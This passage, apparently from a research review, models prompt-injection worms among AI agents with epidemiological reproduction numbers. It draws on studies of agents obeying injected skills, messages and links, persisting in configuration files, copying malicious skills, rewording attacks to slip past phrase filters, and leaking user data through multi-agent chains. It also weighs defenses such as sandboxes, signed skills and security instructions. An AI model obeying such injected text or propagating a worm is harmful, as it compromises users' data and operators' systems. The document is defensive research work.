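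Newer models may be harder targets. In the email contest described earlier, about 6,000 attempts against an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed. But one group's failure is weak evidence about what another could do. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Keeping a defense secret helped only a little in the one case they measured. The search beat that defense 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

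The study evaluated the defenses one at a time, so it has no joint pass-through rate for a carefully chosen stack. It reports that combining several filters failed to stop the attacks. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers.

### Rewording an attack

An attacker may need little computing power to get past a filter that looks for familiar wording. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter for systems in which several models share a task. The filter checks text at six points where one part of the system passes it to another, and blocks sentences that closely resemble any of 20 known attack phrases. The researchers ran each attack on 30 questions and counted an attempt as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer.

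| Attack | Agent model | Success without the gates | Success with the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | GPT-5 | 33% | 17% |
| Direct injection | Qwen3-4B | 80% | 3% |
| Direct injection | Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 10% |
| Reworded injection | GPT-5 | 67% | 67% |
| Reworded injection | Qwen3-4B | 63% | 60% |
| Reworded injection | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 57% |

On the two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the gates stopped most direct injections but made almost no difference once the attacker, who knew the phrase list, reworded the attack. A defender who tested only the original wording on Qwen would have estimated a pass-through rate of about 4%, when the rate for the reworded attack was about 95%.

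The gates also blocked all 30 attacks hidden in a tool's output on each of five agent models. A worm may spread this way, but without the gates at most two of the 30 attacks succeeded on any model, so the gates had little to prevent. The tool was also a mock-up. On GPT-5, much of the existing protection came from a filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which stopped 54 of 90 attacks through tools and memory. An operator who moved those agents to another provider would have to measure the transmission probability again.

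An ordinary language model used as a filter did better against the reworded attacks. With it in place, none succeeded on the two open models and 43% succeeded on GPT-5. But the attacker had reworded those attacks to avoid Hossain and colleagues' phrase list, so these results don't show how well the language model would stop attacks written to get past it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

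1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. At the 10.7% injection rate that Wang and Saxena used for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance would be 68% after ten attempts.

The formula overestimates the chance of success if some targets are consistently harder than others. Suppose that one agent in five always obeys a text and the other four never do. A single attempt on a random agent succeeds 20% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, but ten attempts on the same agent still succeed only 20% of the time, because an agent that resists the first attempt also resists the rest.

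The AgentWorm trials, which allowed up to three attempts per target, show both patterns. The table compares the share of targets whose configuration file contained the worm at the end with the share expected if attempts were independent. The last column is a minimum because it is calculated from complete successes on the first attempt, which excludes cases where the worm sometimes got into the file without completing the rest of the cycle.

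| Model | Complete success, first attempt | Complete success, up to three | Worm in the file, up to three | Minimum if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Success rates for GLM-5 and Nemotron are about 20 percentage points lower than they would be if each retry were independent, so a target that refused once was likely to refuse again. This is probably partly because these two models accepted skills about 90% of the time but web links and direct messages only about 40%, and every retry used the same route. The other three models show no such shortfall. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's rise to randomness in its responses, which means that repeating the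 interaction can eventually work.

A defender who measures only first attempts can wrongly conclude that R is below one. With four contacts and Kimi-K2.5's rates, R is 0.88 counting only first attempts, but 1.6 counting up to three attempts.

However, each retry uses a message that the worm could have sent to a new agent. Three first attempts on three different Kimi agents would produce 0.66 successes on average, compared with 0.40 from up to three attempts on one agent. If software limits the total number of attempts an infected agent can make, and later attempts work no better than first ones, a worm gains nothing by retrying while it still has new agents to try. A limit on the number of agents contacted does not prevent repeated attempts on each one.

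### What copying costs a worm

The evidence so far favors the attacker, but a worm has to both fool an agent and reach the next one with its text still working. In the AgentWorm chains, 74% of hops succeeded when models had to reproduce the text themselves, compared with 96% when a fixed file carried it.

Zhang and colleagues found that rewording gradually made the message less authoritative, as orders turned into suggestions and instructions grew vaguer. Direct messages almost always spread in single-hop trials on the study's default model, so copying seems to act like an extra soft layer that lets through about three quarters of infections. This lowers R, but brings it below one only if it would otherwise have been below about 1.3. Longer chains might lose more, as Morris II's did by the twentieth hop.

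Copying also limits how far an attacker can tune a text. A search may find a text that beats a particular defense only with its exact wording, and it could stop working as soon as a model paraphrases it. We can't tell from Nasr and colleagues' results how common this is.

An attacker can avoid relying on models to copy the worm by having infected agents pass on a link or the name of a skill. But if defenders remove the web page or marketplace listing, every later transmission by that route fails, including those from infected agents that nobody has found. Closing these routes in advance would force the worm to rely on models to copy it.

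Paraphrasing can also help a worm. Zhang and colleagues note that varied copies are harder to catch with an exact-string filter, and the reworded attacks on ChannelGuard show that a filter for similar phrases can miss them too. Paraphrasing may weaken most copies of a worm but still let a few past the filter.

### Evolution below the threshold

A disease that enters people from animals may have an R below one in humans, so each introduction causes a few cases and dies out unless the disease adapts first. Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003) calculated how likely that adaptation is in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*. In their model, each infected person infects a random number of others, averaging R, and each new infection has a probability μ of carrying an evolved strain whose own R is above one.

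An average worm outbreak infects 1 / (1 − R) agents, including the seed, so the seed leads to R / (1 − R) further infections. If each of these has a probability μ of producing a fitter variant, the risk per seed is roughly μ × R / (1 − R). With μ at 0.1%, an R of 0.9 gives an average of nine further infections and a risk of about 0.9%, while an R of 0.5 gives one further infection and a risk of about 0.1%. The table applies the full model to a few values of R, using an illustrative μ.

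| R of the original worm | Further infections per seed | Risk of a fitter variant, one seed | Risk from 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 3.5% | 97% |

(The rough formula would give 9.9% in the bottom row. It overshoots because most of the infections occur in a few large outbreaks, each of which may produce several variants.)

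A fitter variant can still die out by chance. If its R is 1.5, it has about a 58% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, which lowers the 0.9% to about 0.5%. Antia and colleagues found that the overall risk depends much more on the original strain's R than on the evolved strain's. Keeping the original R well below one matters even more if the worm needs several changes. If it needs two and the first brings no advantage, the risk per seed is about 0.008% at an original R of 0.9 and 0.0001% at 0.5, a nearly eightyfold difference instead of a ninefold one. The risk is lower still if the first change makes the worm worse at spreading.

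The weakened virus in the live oral polio vaccine has an R below one by design but can similarly evolve to spread better, as *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* points out. According to the paper, its results on evolution should also apply to diseases that vaccination or drugs have pushed below the threshold. A worm held below one by layered defenses is in the same position. Even an R far below one may not prevent an outbreak. In a simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution*, a disease with an initial R of 0.25 had almost vanished when a much fitter variant appeared and spread widely. That run used a mutation rate 100 times higher than in the paper's ordinary pandemic scenario.

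Nobody knows μ for prompt worms, and the AgentWorm chains suggest that rewording usually harms the worm. The model also leaves out an attacker who watches which copies spread, improves the best one and releases it again. A low R leaves that attacker fewer copies to learn from, but doesn't stop them from writing a better text from scratch.

Keeping R well below one protects against modest improvements in an attack, whatever their source. An 11% rise in transmission probability would bring a worm with an R of 0.9 to the threshold, while a worm with an R of 0.5 would reach it only if the probability doubled. Allowing up to three attempts raised AgentWorm's success by between 17% on GLM-5 and 82% on Kimi-K2.5. With the same number of contacts, gains of that size on all five models would push an R of 0.9 above one but leave an R of 0.5 below it. Only a strict limit on contacts or a closed path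 would help against the jump from 2% to 96%.

### A test that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about the highest R an attacker can reach against a full stack of layers with a given amount of effort. Nobody has measured this. To do so, researchers would give attackers complete knowledge of the defenses and a practice population of agents, and ask for a text that keeps spreading. They would then freeze the text and release it among agents the attackers had never seen, with different owners' instructions and a realistic mixture of models. The score would be the number of new infections per infected agent over several generations, whether or not the payload ran.

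The attackers should include people as well as automated searches, because people did much better in Nasr and colleagues' comparison. Researchers would also have to check the successes by hand, as that team did, because attacks can fool automated graders. They would need to retest the most successful text in new trials, since the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If each agent has five contacts, it takes about 340 measured contacts to show that an R of 0.8 is two standard errors below the threshold of 1.

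*Mind Viruses* came closest to this design with an evolutionary search for payloads that would beat a one-paragraph warning. But this was a single search against one soft layer, with far fewer tries than a determined attacker could make.

The most useful result would be a curve showing the highest R attackers had reached after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. If R passed one after a few hundred attempts, soft layers could not be trusted to contain a worm, whatever their scores on fixed attacks. If it leveled off at 0.5 despite further attempts, the case for imperfect layers would be much stronger than it is now. That still wouldn't prove the layers could contain a worm, because a better attacker might succeed later.

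## Whether one reproduction number describes a real population of agents

An attack test like that would measure R for one practice population. A real population can have a very different R even with the same worm text and defense layers. Agents may stay infected for months instead of minutes, a few of them may have hundreds of contacts, and a model that rejects a message in one setting may act on it in another.

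### How long an infection lasts

Experiments usually measure a single exchange or a short cycle. The AgentWorm reproduction numbers, 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5, cover only one cycle, and R for the whole infection also depends on how many cycles it lasts.

An AgentWorm infection lasts until someone removes it. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and all 90 configuration files still contained the worm at the end. The payload ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route of infection.

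At the study's cleanup rate of 5% per cycle, an agent stays infected for an average of 1 / 0.05 = 20 cycles and makes 100 contacts in that time, which gives the earlier limit of 0.01 on p. A defender who had reduced p to 0.03 would calculate an R of 0.15 from one cycle, but R over the whole infection would be 3.

Those 100 contacts may not be with 100 different agents. Suppose an agent talks to the same five peers in every cycle, and one of them infected it. It then has only four peers left to infect, so R can't exceed four. A peer escapes only if it resists every contact until the infected agent is clean again. If γ is the chance of cleanup per cycle, the chance of escaping is

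γ(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − γ)(1 − p)]

and R is four times the chance of not escaping. The table applies the different ways of counting to the same two success rates, 0.40 and 0.84.

| What R counts | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle, five contacts | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole infection, 100 different agents | 40 | 84 |
| Whole infection, same five peers | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' threshold ratio | 21 | 32 |

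Meeting the same peers repeatedly lowers R a lot when p is high, but much less near the threshold. With five fixed peers, R reaches one at a p of about 0.016 instead of 0.01. This calculation treats each contact as an independent chance of infection, but some models in the AgentWorm trials tended to keep refusing after they had refused once, which would lower R further. It also ignores reinfection after cleanup, which would raise R.

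Whether a worm spreads can also depend on when operators clean up infected agents. In one of Zhang and colleagues' projections, each agent has one contact per cycle, infection succeeds 63% of the time, and operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle. Their threshold ratio is 0.70, and the worm dies out. But if an infection lasts two cycles on average, with a 63% chance of transmission in each, R is 1.26. Their method lets operators clean up agents in the same cycle they caught the worm, so the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1.63 × 0.5 = 0.815 each cycle. If operators clean up only agents that were already infected when the cycle began, the factor is 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13, and the worm spreads.

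### Unequal numbers of contacts

Zhang and colleagues also assume that every agent has the same number of contacts. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 95% of agents have two links to other agents over the course of an infection and 5% have 100. The mean is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9

At a p of 0.1, multiplying by the mean gives an R of 0.69, which looks safe.

But a worm doesn't reach agents at random. It travels along links, and an agent with 100 links is 50 times as likely to be at the end of a given link as an agent with two. Although only 5% of agents are hubs, they account for 5 / 6.9, or about 72%, of link ends. The average number of links for an agent that the worm reaches is therefore

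(0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 100²) / 6.9 = 73

One of those links leads back to the agent that infected it, which leaves 72. At a p of 0.1, R is 7.2.

Both figures are correct averages, but they describe different agents. A randomly chosen seed infects an average of 0.69 others, while the agents infected after that infect an average of 7.2 each. Researchers who planted the worm in random agents and counted only the first generation of infections would wrongly conclude that it could not spread. They might not notice the mistake for a while, because 95% of seeds would have only two links and most of those would infect no other agents. Even so, a random seed would have about a 19% chance of starting a lasting outbreak.

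The example assumes two-way links that connect agents at random. On many platforms links run one way, so an account with 100 readers may read only two others, which makes it no easier to infect than a typical account. If the number of agents an agent reads is unrelated to the number that read it, the worm reaches typical agents and R is 0.69. R is higher when the agents that read the most also have the most readers, as might happen with an assistant that handles a whole company's email.

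Defenders can also lower R efficiently by limiting hubs' links. In the example with two-way links, a cap of 24 links per agent would lower R to 0.95, and a cap of ten would lower it to 0.27. Either cap would leave 95% of the agents unaffected. Without a cap, getting R below one would require reducing p from 0.1 to less than 0.014 for every agent.

### Several classes of agent

Agents also differ in what they can send and to whom. Epidemiologists represent such differences with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new infections one infected member of each class causes in every class. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an example with two classes and invented values. In it, networked agents can write messages and shared files, while isolated agents mostly work alone but use some of what the networked agents produce.

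| One infected agent of this class | New networked infections | New isolated infections |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each class on its own is below the threshold, at 0.75 and 0.45. But starting from 100 infected networked agents, the next generation contains 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, a total of 115. Those infect 75 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.55, or about 78, networked agents and 75 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.45 = 48 isolated ones, for a total of about 126. The generation after that has about 138. The growth factor settles at 1.092, whichever class the worm starts in. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which plays the role of R for the whole population. If the four entries are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it equals

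[a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

The loop between the classes explains the growth. Within its own class, one networked infection leads to a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 networked agents, counting itself. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of these leads to a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, isolated agents, which together infect 1.82 × 0.55 = 1 networked agent. One trip around the loop therefore turns one networked infection into 1.6. In general, two classes that are each below one can sustain an outbreak together if

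b × c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14.

The controls in the example reduce the entries to 0.35 and 0.08 in the top row and 0.10 and 0.12 in the bottom row, which gives an overall reproduction number of 0.381. A smaller change would have been enough to bring it below one, such as reducing only the rate at which networked agents infect isolated ones, from 0.40 to just under 0.25.

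The error in this example comes from testing each class separately. Counting every infection a networked agent caused, in both classes, would have given 1.15, which is above one. The matrix shows which interface to fix, but it needs more data, since a matrix for five classes has 25 entries. Like a single R, it also leaves out initial infections, such as those caused when a software update delivers the worm to thousands of agents at once.

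### What the agent is already doing

Even a single agent may not have a fixed chance of infection. Wu and colleagues treat a session, one running conversation with its own context, as the unit of infection. The same model can be clean in one session and infected in another at the same time, and a session that recovers can be infected again.

The harm rates given earlier come from their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20. They were 0–5% on normal tasks and 40–95% after a handoff, in which the agent received a record of unsafe work and an instruction to continue. A model modified to refuse less had written these records, which stopped just before the prohibited action. In a third condition, the researchers made the same malicious request directly. They counted harm only if the agent itself carried out the prohibited action, according to a log it couldn't alter.

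Depending on the model configuration, agents caused harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often after a handoff than after a direct request for the same thing. An estimate of p based on direct malicious requests could therefore be much too low. If each infected session hands work to three others, this gap adds between 0.15 and 1.35 to R.

The normal-task rate is a seed rate and doesn't belong in R, because it measures how often agents start misbehaving without outside influence. It is also poorly measured. Each configuration attempted each of the 20 scenarios once per condition, so a rate of 5% means one failure, and even zero failures would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14%.

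The handoff rate is closer to p but may overestimate or underestimate it. An agent could carry out the prohibited action without spreading it to other agents. It could also pass on an unsafe plan without acting on it, which this benchmark would not count. Real messages between agents may also be less persuasive than a record presented as the agent's own unfinished work. Wu and colleagues did not measure contact rates, recovery rates or R itself, and they say doing so requires experiments on whole groups of agents with detailed logging.

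### EVOMAL compares a calculated R with actual spread

A different team, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), ran roughly this kind of experiment in *EVOMAL*. They measured the factors that make up R, multiplied them, and then let the infection run to see whether it grew.

Researchers studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs called skills. For each task, the agent retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match the task, reads them, writes a new skill and stores it. The researchers placed eight malicious skills among 232 ordinary ones. If an agent copied the malicious part into a new skill, agents could retrieve that skill for later tasks and spread the malicious part further. The infection spreads from skill to skill, so R is the number of newly infected skills per infected skill.

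In a single round of 153 programming tasks, agents stored a newly infected skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on which of six models they ran on. Agents on all six models retrieved a planted skill on 78.4% of tasks, so the differences came from how often they copied what they retrieved.

For spread over several rounds, the team calculated

R = c × q × φ

where c is the chance that an agent copies an infected skill after retrieving it, q is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill, and φ is the share of new skills that the library keeps. The product works like k × p, with q and φ determining the number of contacts. The team then removed the planted skills after the first round and ran five more. In each round, new skills written by the agents replaced half of the library.

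| Model | Copying (c) | Retrieval (q) | Persistence (φ) | Calculated R | Observed growth per round | Final infection rate relative to first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.44 | 18.3 | 0.91 | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| Devstral | 0.52 | 16.7 | 0.76 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.45 | 12.3 | 1.00 | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.32 | 18.5 | 0.76 | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| MiniMax | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
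| GPT-OSS | 0.20 | 6.5 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The formula's predictions partly matched the results. Qwen3 had the highest calculated R and the strongest growth, with agents storing infected skills on 68% of tasks by the end. Infections declined in the two models with the lowest calculated R. The results also support the idea that copying alone isn't enough for an infection to grow, because Devstral and DeepSeek had the highest copying rates and neither infection grew.

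However, the formula failed to predict which side of the threshold each model was on. It put all six models above one, but infections grew on only two. Devstral's steady infection rate may not contradict the formula, since a worm with an R above one also levels off when it runs short of new hosts. GPT-OSS is hard to classify after five rounds. But infections almost vanished on DeepSeek and MiniMax, even though DeepSeek's calculated R was 5.51. The calculated values were 1.5 to 12 times the observed growth rates, although the observed rate would understate R for any infection that was filling up a small library.

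The error came mainly from q. The researchers had measured it by adding each infected skill alone to the original library and counting the tasks that retrieved it. In the later rounds, infected skills competed for retrieval with everything else the agents had written. Agents on DeepSeek and MiniMax retrieved no infected copies in 765 tasks each, while agents on the other four models retrieved infected copies between 287 and 741 times. If q is zero, so is R, however readily the agents copy. Wu, Shi and colleagues suspect that the models' own uninfected skills crowded out the infected ones, but they have not tested this directly.

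The copying rate changed in the opposite direction for three models. Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS copied infected skills written by agents 1.34 to 1.44 times as often as the planted ones, while Devstral copied both about equally often. Multiplying the factors is reasonable, but factors measured separately at the start may no longer be accurate once the infection has changed the population.

R also depended on factors that have little to do with security. The team left the planted skills in place and varied the share of DeepSeek's library replaced each round. At 25%, the infection never grew beyond its first-round level. At 50%, it leveled off at about 53% of tasks, and at 75% it reached 60% and was still rising at the end. R also varied with the type of work. In the single-round test, DeepSeek stored infected skills on 84% of tasks from pytest, a software-testing project, but on 16% of tasks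 from the web framework Django and none from the mathematics library SymPy. On a second set of programming tasks, DeepSeek's overall rate fell from 41.8% to 24.6% while MiniMax's rose from 20.3% to 30.7%, so a ranking of models from one workload may not hold for another.

### Cleaning up the seeds and cutting one factor

Wu, Shi and colleagues count three of the six models, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Devstral, as still infected five rounds after the planted skills were removed. GPT-OSS also stayed at half its original rate. Removing what the attacker submitted ends an outbreak only if the copies can't sustain themselves, so defenders may have to search for every copy.

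The team proposes two defenses, each aimed at one factor in the product. The first, which they call a counter-prompt, acts on c. It adds four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it not to reproduce the kind of text that encourages copying. In the main attack, the counter-prompt lowered the share of tasks that produced an infected skill to 1.8% or less on every model. The highest share across all the variants they tried was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. Agents completed about as many tasks as before but copied harmless helper code somewhat less often.

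Qwen3's other two factors multiply to about 16.6, so c has to fall below about 6% to bring its calculated R below one. A 1.8% infection rate implies a c of less than 3%, which gives a calculated R of less than 0.5. That result is reassuring because the formula overestimated spread for every model, but the counter-prompt is still a soft layer.

The other defense acts on q by letting agents retrieve only skills that a trusted curator has signed. Anything an agent writes goes into a quarantine area that the retrieval system can't reach. Wu, Shi and colleagues prove that an agent's infected skills then have a negligible chance of spreading, whichever model it uses and however the attacker designs the skill. The proof assumes that agents can't forge or obtain signatures and that quarantined skills don't leak back through other channels, such as logs or memory summaries.

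This hard boundary reduces R to essentially zero without making any agent more resistant. It doesn't stop direct infections from a malicious skill that the curator signs by mistake. It also gives up much of the benefit of agents learning from their own work. If curators review and release some agent-written skills, the proof no longer applies, and R depends on how often the curators miss an infected one.

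### Estimating R and reporting it

The most direct way to estimate R in a deployment is to take a group of infected agents, count how many others each one infected, and average the counts.

The group should consist of agents that caught the worm from other agents, because in the example with hubs, randomly chosen seeds gave an estimate of 0.69 when the true R was 7.2. The researchers also have to wait until each infection is over. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle and the researchers stop counting five cycles after each infection, they see only about 23% of its contacts, and would measure a true R of 4 as 0.9. They also need a separate count for each pair of agent classes and a separate estimate for each worm text in circulation.

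The closer R is to one, the larger the sampling error is relative to the gap between them. If infections occur independently and each contact carries a small risk, the standard error of the estimate is about √(R / N), where N is the number of infected agents traced. The table shows the N needed to put the estimate two standard errors below one.

| True R | Infected agents to trace |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 |
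| 0.90 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 1,520 |
| 0.99 | 39,600 |

If a few agents cause most of the infections, the counts vary more and the numbers needed are higher.

It is also hard to tell whether R is above or below one by watching whether an outbreak grows. Starting from 100 infected agents, an R of 0.95 leads on average to 77 infections in the fifth generation, with a standard deviation of about 19. An R of 1.05 leads to 128, with a standard deviation of about 27, so a count of 100 would fit either. Wu, Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this: over T rounds, the average number of infections barely changes if T × |ln R| is small. This applies to two of their own results. Gemma 4's infection rate rose by about five percentage points over five rounds, but with 153 tasks per round, that is only about one standard error. Devstral's decline was even smaller. The experiment therefore can't show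 that R was above one for Gemma 4 and below one for Devstral.

A published R is therefore hard to interpret without the number of contacts, the length of infection, the mix of agents and tasks, and a statement of whether it counts agents, sessions or files. It also needs a range. In the earlier example with three imperfect layers, R was 0.91. If a defender had estimated that from 100 traced infections, the 95% range would be about 0.72 to 1.10, so the defender could not yet claim that R was below 1. It would take about 450 traced infections to bring the whole range below 1. Adding a fourth independent layer would lower R to 0.54, and a few dozen traced infections would then be plenty.

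## What soft layers and hard boundaries achieved in tests, and at what cost

In that example, each layer let through 60% of infectious messages. That figure was invented, but it is close to a measured one. Zhang and colleagues gave agents in their AgentWorm trials written security instructions, and with the strictest set the worm succeeded 57% as often as with none. They also tested two restrictions that OpenClaw's ordinary software enforces, so their results can be used to compare soft layers and harder controls directly against the same worm.

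### Written security instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of instructions, taken from guides and templates that OpenClaw users share. The first level covers general caution, such as treating links as potentially hostile. The second adds that web pages, documents and other users' messages are data, never instructions. The third adds that the agent must not change its own configuration files when a message, web page or skill contains instructions to do so. The team ran 180 trials at each level, covering every route and payload on four of the five models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super.

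| Instructions | Web link | Skill | Direct message | Overall success | R, five contacts | R, two contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 3.25 | 1.30 |
| General caution | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 1.10 |
| Plus outside content is data | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.65 | 1.06 |
| Plus protection of configuration files | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.74 |

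The last two columns give illustrative values of R, calculated by multiplying the overall success rate by an assumed number of contacts over the whole infection. Even the strictest instructions leave R well above one with five contacts, but they bring it below one with two. The two-contact result holds after allowing for sampling error, since the 95% range for the success rate is about 0.30 to 0.44, which gives an R of 0.60 to 0.88.

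The overall success rate doesn't count agents that spread the worm without running its payload. With no defenses, these four models passed the worm on in 76% of trials, compared with an overall success rate of 65%. If the same ratio held under the strictest instructions, R with two contacts would be about 0.87, which is still below one, but a smaller improvement in the attack could push it above one. The trials used the worm's fixed templates, which nobody had rewritten to get around the instructions.

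The second level hardly improved on the first. The apparent rise for skills, from 0.65 to 0.75, could be due to chance, with 60 trials at each level. In the records of failed defenses, Zhang and colleagues usually found that the agent had read the security rule and the worm's text from the same configuration file, given them equal authority, and followed whichever offered more concrete steps. Adding more rules to that file may not help much, because the agent would give a worm's text there as much authority as any rule.

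What the instructions forbid may matter more than how many there are. The one-paragraph warning in *Mind Viruses* and the counter-prompt in EVOMAL both told agents not to pass on or reproduce certain text, and both suppressed spread far more than these general security rules did. This is only a hint, because the worms and agents were different in each study, but such a warning would be easy to test against AgentWorm.

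### Agents that spread a worm without running its payload

OpenClaw can restrict agents to a short list of approved commands or block commands entirely. Zhang and colleagues treated these two settings as one condition because each blocked all three payloads. They also tested the sandbox, an isolated container where the agent's tools run. The agent can change files there, but the changes never reach the real configuration file, and the container discards them when the session ends. Each condition again had 180 trials.

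| Outcome | No control | Commands blocked | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm in the configuration file | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Payload ran | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent passed the worm on | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Overall success | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| R with five contacts, from the rate of passing on | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0 |

Blocking commands reduced the worm's overall success rate to zero, but only because no payload ran. The worm still spread almost as well as before. Out of 100 exposed agents with commands blocked, about 75 would have the worm in their configuration file and about 70 would send it to others. The worm got into the file because OpenClaw agents write files with a separate tool that the command restrictions don't cover.

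Estimating R from overall success would give zero here, but the better estimate is 3.5. The difference matters because if an operator later relaxes the restriction, or the attacker switches to a payload that needs no commands, the attacker already has a large population of infected agents to use. Blocking commands doesn't contain the worm, but it is still worth doing because it reduces the damage each infected agent can cause.

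The sandbox stopped both persistence and propagation, with no infections in 180 trials. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a true infection rate of up to about 1.7%, which would give an R below 0.1 with five contacts. Each combination of model, route and payload had only five trials. Zhang and colleagues argue that more trials would add nothing because the container blocks the write whatever the model outputs.

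That argument covers writing to the file, but not every way of spreading. The propagation test used a fresh channel, so it would have missed a worm that spread within the original conversation before the session ended. A sandbox around an agent's tools can't remove text from a mailbox or chat history outside the container, and Morris II persisted in stored email. The result also assumes that the container has no flaw that lets the agent write outside it.

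Ordinary software doesn't always provide a hard boundary. Like Yang's rules, the skill scanner in Hermes Agent stops only what it detects, whereas the sandbox confines every write. The scanner checks new skills against more than 65 rules before Hermes installs them. It blocked the original AgentWorm payloads on every attempt but none of the versions that Zhang and colleagues adapted to it. The adapted worm had a success rate of 0.57, compared with 0.91 for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Part of that drop came from Hermes loading the full text of a skill only when the agent requests it.

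### Soft layers that worked better together

Before AgentWorm, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested combinations of soft defenses against a worm that spread along a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, document or web page, and the others refined its output. The paper proposed a simple defense called LLM tagging, which labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so that the next agent can tell it didn't come from the user.

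Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. Another defense, which inserts a special symbol throughout text from other agents, stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then changed the attack to counter the symbol, and 76% of attacks got through. But when they combined the symbol with tagging, none got through.

| Defense combined with tagging | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Special symbol throughout agents' text | 0% |
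| Instruction never to modify the user's request | 3% |
| User's request repeated around other agents' text | 16% |

If the symbol and the tags had worked independently, about 72% of attacks would have got past both (0.76 × 0.95). None did, so the two defenses strengthened each other, perhaps because the agent could learn from the tags what the symbol was for. Dependence between layers can therefore help defenders as well as hurt them, and testing each layer alone would reveal neither this benefit nor a shared weakness.

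The result is from 2024 and is no longer a good guide to security. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones could get past such defenses. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later defeated two similar defenses, although the team tested each one alone, not in these pairs. In AgentWorm, telling agents that other users' messages are only data made little difference.

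A second experiment in *Prompt Infection* suggests a more promising layer. In a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents, each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. The worm infected the entire town when its text could inflate its own rating, but died out after about three turns when it couldn't. A memory system that keeps stored text from influencing its own ranking could therefore stop some worms without making agents any better at recognizing them.

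### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a hard-boundary design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates untrusted text from decisions about what an agent does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts or summarizes whatever the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check that data against security policies before each tool call.

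CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. If the program says to send the user's meeting notes to her colleague, a malicious sentence in the notes can't make the program send them to anyone else. But the text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs and can make a summary false. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

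That result was for single agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the guarantee doesn't carry over to several agents working together. In their demonstration, every agent runs CaMeL. A coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then asks a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contains a malicious instruction, which the first two agents correctly handle as untrusted data. But the coordinator puts the summary into its written request to the third agent, which treats everything in that request as coming from its user and so also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

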